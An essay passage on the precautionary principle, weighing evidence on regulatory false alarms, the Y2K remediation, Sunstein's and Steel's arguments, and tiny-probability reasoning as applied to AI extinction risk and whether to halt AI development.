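Critics of precaution often say it leads governments to regulate trivial or imaginary dangers. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for such cases by searching the policy literature and interviewing experts on regulation. They found 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four were in fact false alarms.

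The figure of four out of 88 doesn't measure how often regulators raise false alarms, because the list includes only cases that someone had called false alarms. If the judgments are right, critics make the accusation too readily. To measure how common false alarms are, researchers would need a sample of all precautionary rules, including needless ones that cost too little for anyone to complain about.

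The judgments are also in dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, calls counting false alarms an excellent idea, but says that Hansen and colleagues used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. If, for example, half of the other 84 cases were uncertain, and half of those later proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 25, or 28% of the list.

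Collections of misses have a similar problem. The examples in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* include radiation, with injuries reported in 1896, and asbestos, with a clear warning in 1898. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in a later volume, acknowledges that most of the cases in the agency's reports are misses. The agency set out to learn from well-known hazards, so its list is not a sound basis for estimating how often early warnings come true.

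The agency points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, and fall on particular people, while the harm from doing nothing is vaguer, more widely spread and later. A factory owner knows what a new safety rule costs, but someone who falls ill decades after breathing asbestos may never learn why. This may be why people notice false alarms more than misses, and it would lead them to complain too much about precaution in ordinary regulation. This explanation may not apply to AI, where the feared harm is sudden and would affect everyone.

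### Whether Y2K was a false alarm

The Y2K bug is harder to classify as a false alarm or a real threat than Pinker or the reprogrammers suggest, because major failures at midnight were unlikely whether the bug had never been serious or programmers had fixed it in time.

Pinker has better evidence in the countries and small businesses that did nothing and had no problems. They are a rough control group, but they differed from the places that prepared. A country with few computers had less to lose, and a small firm may have been running software that its maker had already fixed for all its customers. Pinker also says that very few programs both contained the bug and did much arithmetic with the current year. This is stronger evidence than the lack of trouble because it is about the software itself.

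Part of the money could have been well spent even if much of it was wasted. Suppose that without repairs there was some chance of $2 trillion in damage, and that the $100 billion of repairs removed 80% of that risk. The programme was then worthwhile if the chance of damage was above 6.25%, which is 100 / (0.8 × 2,000). If the first $20 billion went to banks, power stations and hospitals and removed 70% of the risk, that part was worthwhile if the chance was above about 1.4%. The other $80 billion removed only another 10% of the original risk, so it was worthwhile only if the chance was above 40%. Pinker's example of small businesses is evidence that the later repairs did little good, but not that banks should have left their systems alone.

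Programmers could check for the Y2K bug in advance by setting a computer's clock forward. People can't test a superintelligent AI before it exists, although they can test the systems that come before it. This makes it harder to tell early whether a warning about AI is a false alarm or a real danger.

### When precaution forbids everything

Some people would avoid these calculations by adopting a general rule of caution. Koplin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of precautionary principle. A negative principle holds only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental damage. A positive principle requires precautions against particular dangers, and its strongest form requires eliminating any possible threat, however unlikely and whatever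 the cost.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution. Building superintelligent AI might kill everyone, so the principle forbids building it. But halting AI might leave people to die from diseases it would have cured, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers, often the most vivid or unfamiliar ones.

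The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a sensible principle needn't contradict itself. He says people should state how much harm, and how much evidence of it, is enough to call for a precaution, and then hold the precaution to the same standard. If it fails, they should change the precaution or the standard. Among the precautions that pass, they should prefer the least costly. Steel also points out that Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to the negative principle, which rules out only a bad argument for delay.

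Outside testing would easily pass Steel's test, because nobody has described a credible way for it to cause a catastrophe. A long halt is more doubtful. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligent AI could protect people from other threats, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the rest. Suppose a ten-year halt would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 5% to 2.5%. If the other threats that AI would have removed carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the halt adds about 1 percentage point of risk from them and still lowers the total. At 0.3% a year, it adds about 3 points and makes extinction more likely overall.

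Sunstein proposes a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes, to be used when people can't say how probable the outcomes are. Under this rule, people should compare the worst possible outcome of each option and avoid the option whose worst outcome is most severe, unless avoiding it would be extremely costly or would risk another catastrophe.

Pinker argues that nobody can give a meaningful probability to an unprecedented disaster. Under Sunstein's rule, that is a reason for more caution about AI. Pinker could answer that the rule applies only to credible dangers and that AI catastrophe isn't one. He would then be relying on his arguments about how AI works rather than on the claim that the probabilities are meaningless.

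### Tiny probabilities and rival alarms

Pascal's mugging can arise even when the possible loss is finite. If ten million billion people could live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten million lives. Almost any precaution would seem worthwhile to avoid that loss.

But many other alarms would qualify too. Pinker mentions the astrophysicist Martin Rees's warnings that particle collider experiments might create a black hole, or a "strangelet" that would swallow all the matter in the universe. Nobody can prove that the chance of either is below one in a billion, and inventive people can always think of more such dangers. If each one justified spending 1% of the world's income, a hundred would use up all of it.

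People can also invent alarms that support opposite actions. One person might claim a one-in-a-billion chance that building AI will doom humanity, and another might claim the same chance that failing to build it will. Both expected losses are enormous, and they cancel out. If the first person changes their number to two in a billion, the calculation favors halting AI development, even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

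Estimates this small also tend to be unreliable, even when the reasoning behind them is probably sound. Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

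A reasonable response is to ignore any alarm that isn't supported by evidence other alarms lack, and to rank precautions against the rest by how much harm each dollar prevents. Jones's calculation avoids much of the problem because its probabilities aren't tiny and because it gives no weight to future generations, so *L* is large but limited.

Doubts about tiny estimates apply to sceptics as well. LeCun puts the chance of an AI disaster below 0.01%, which, on the assumptions above, is too low to justify even testing. But someone who was 99% sure that LeCun's figure was right, and gave a 1% chance to Hinton's lower figure of 10%, should put the overall chance at about 0.11%, just above the threshold for testing. This argument gives no reason to reconsider strangelets, because Hinton's estimate has some support from other researchers and from tests of existing systems, whereas a newly invented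 story has none.
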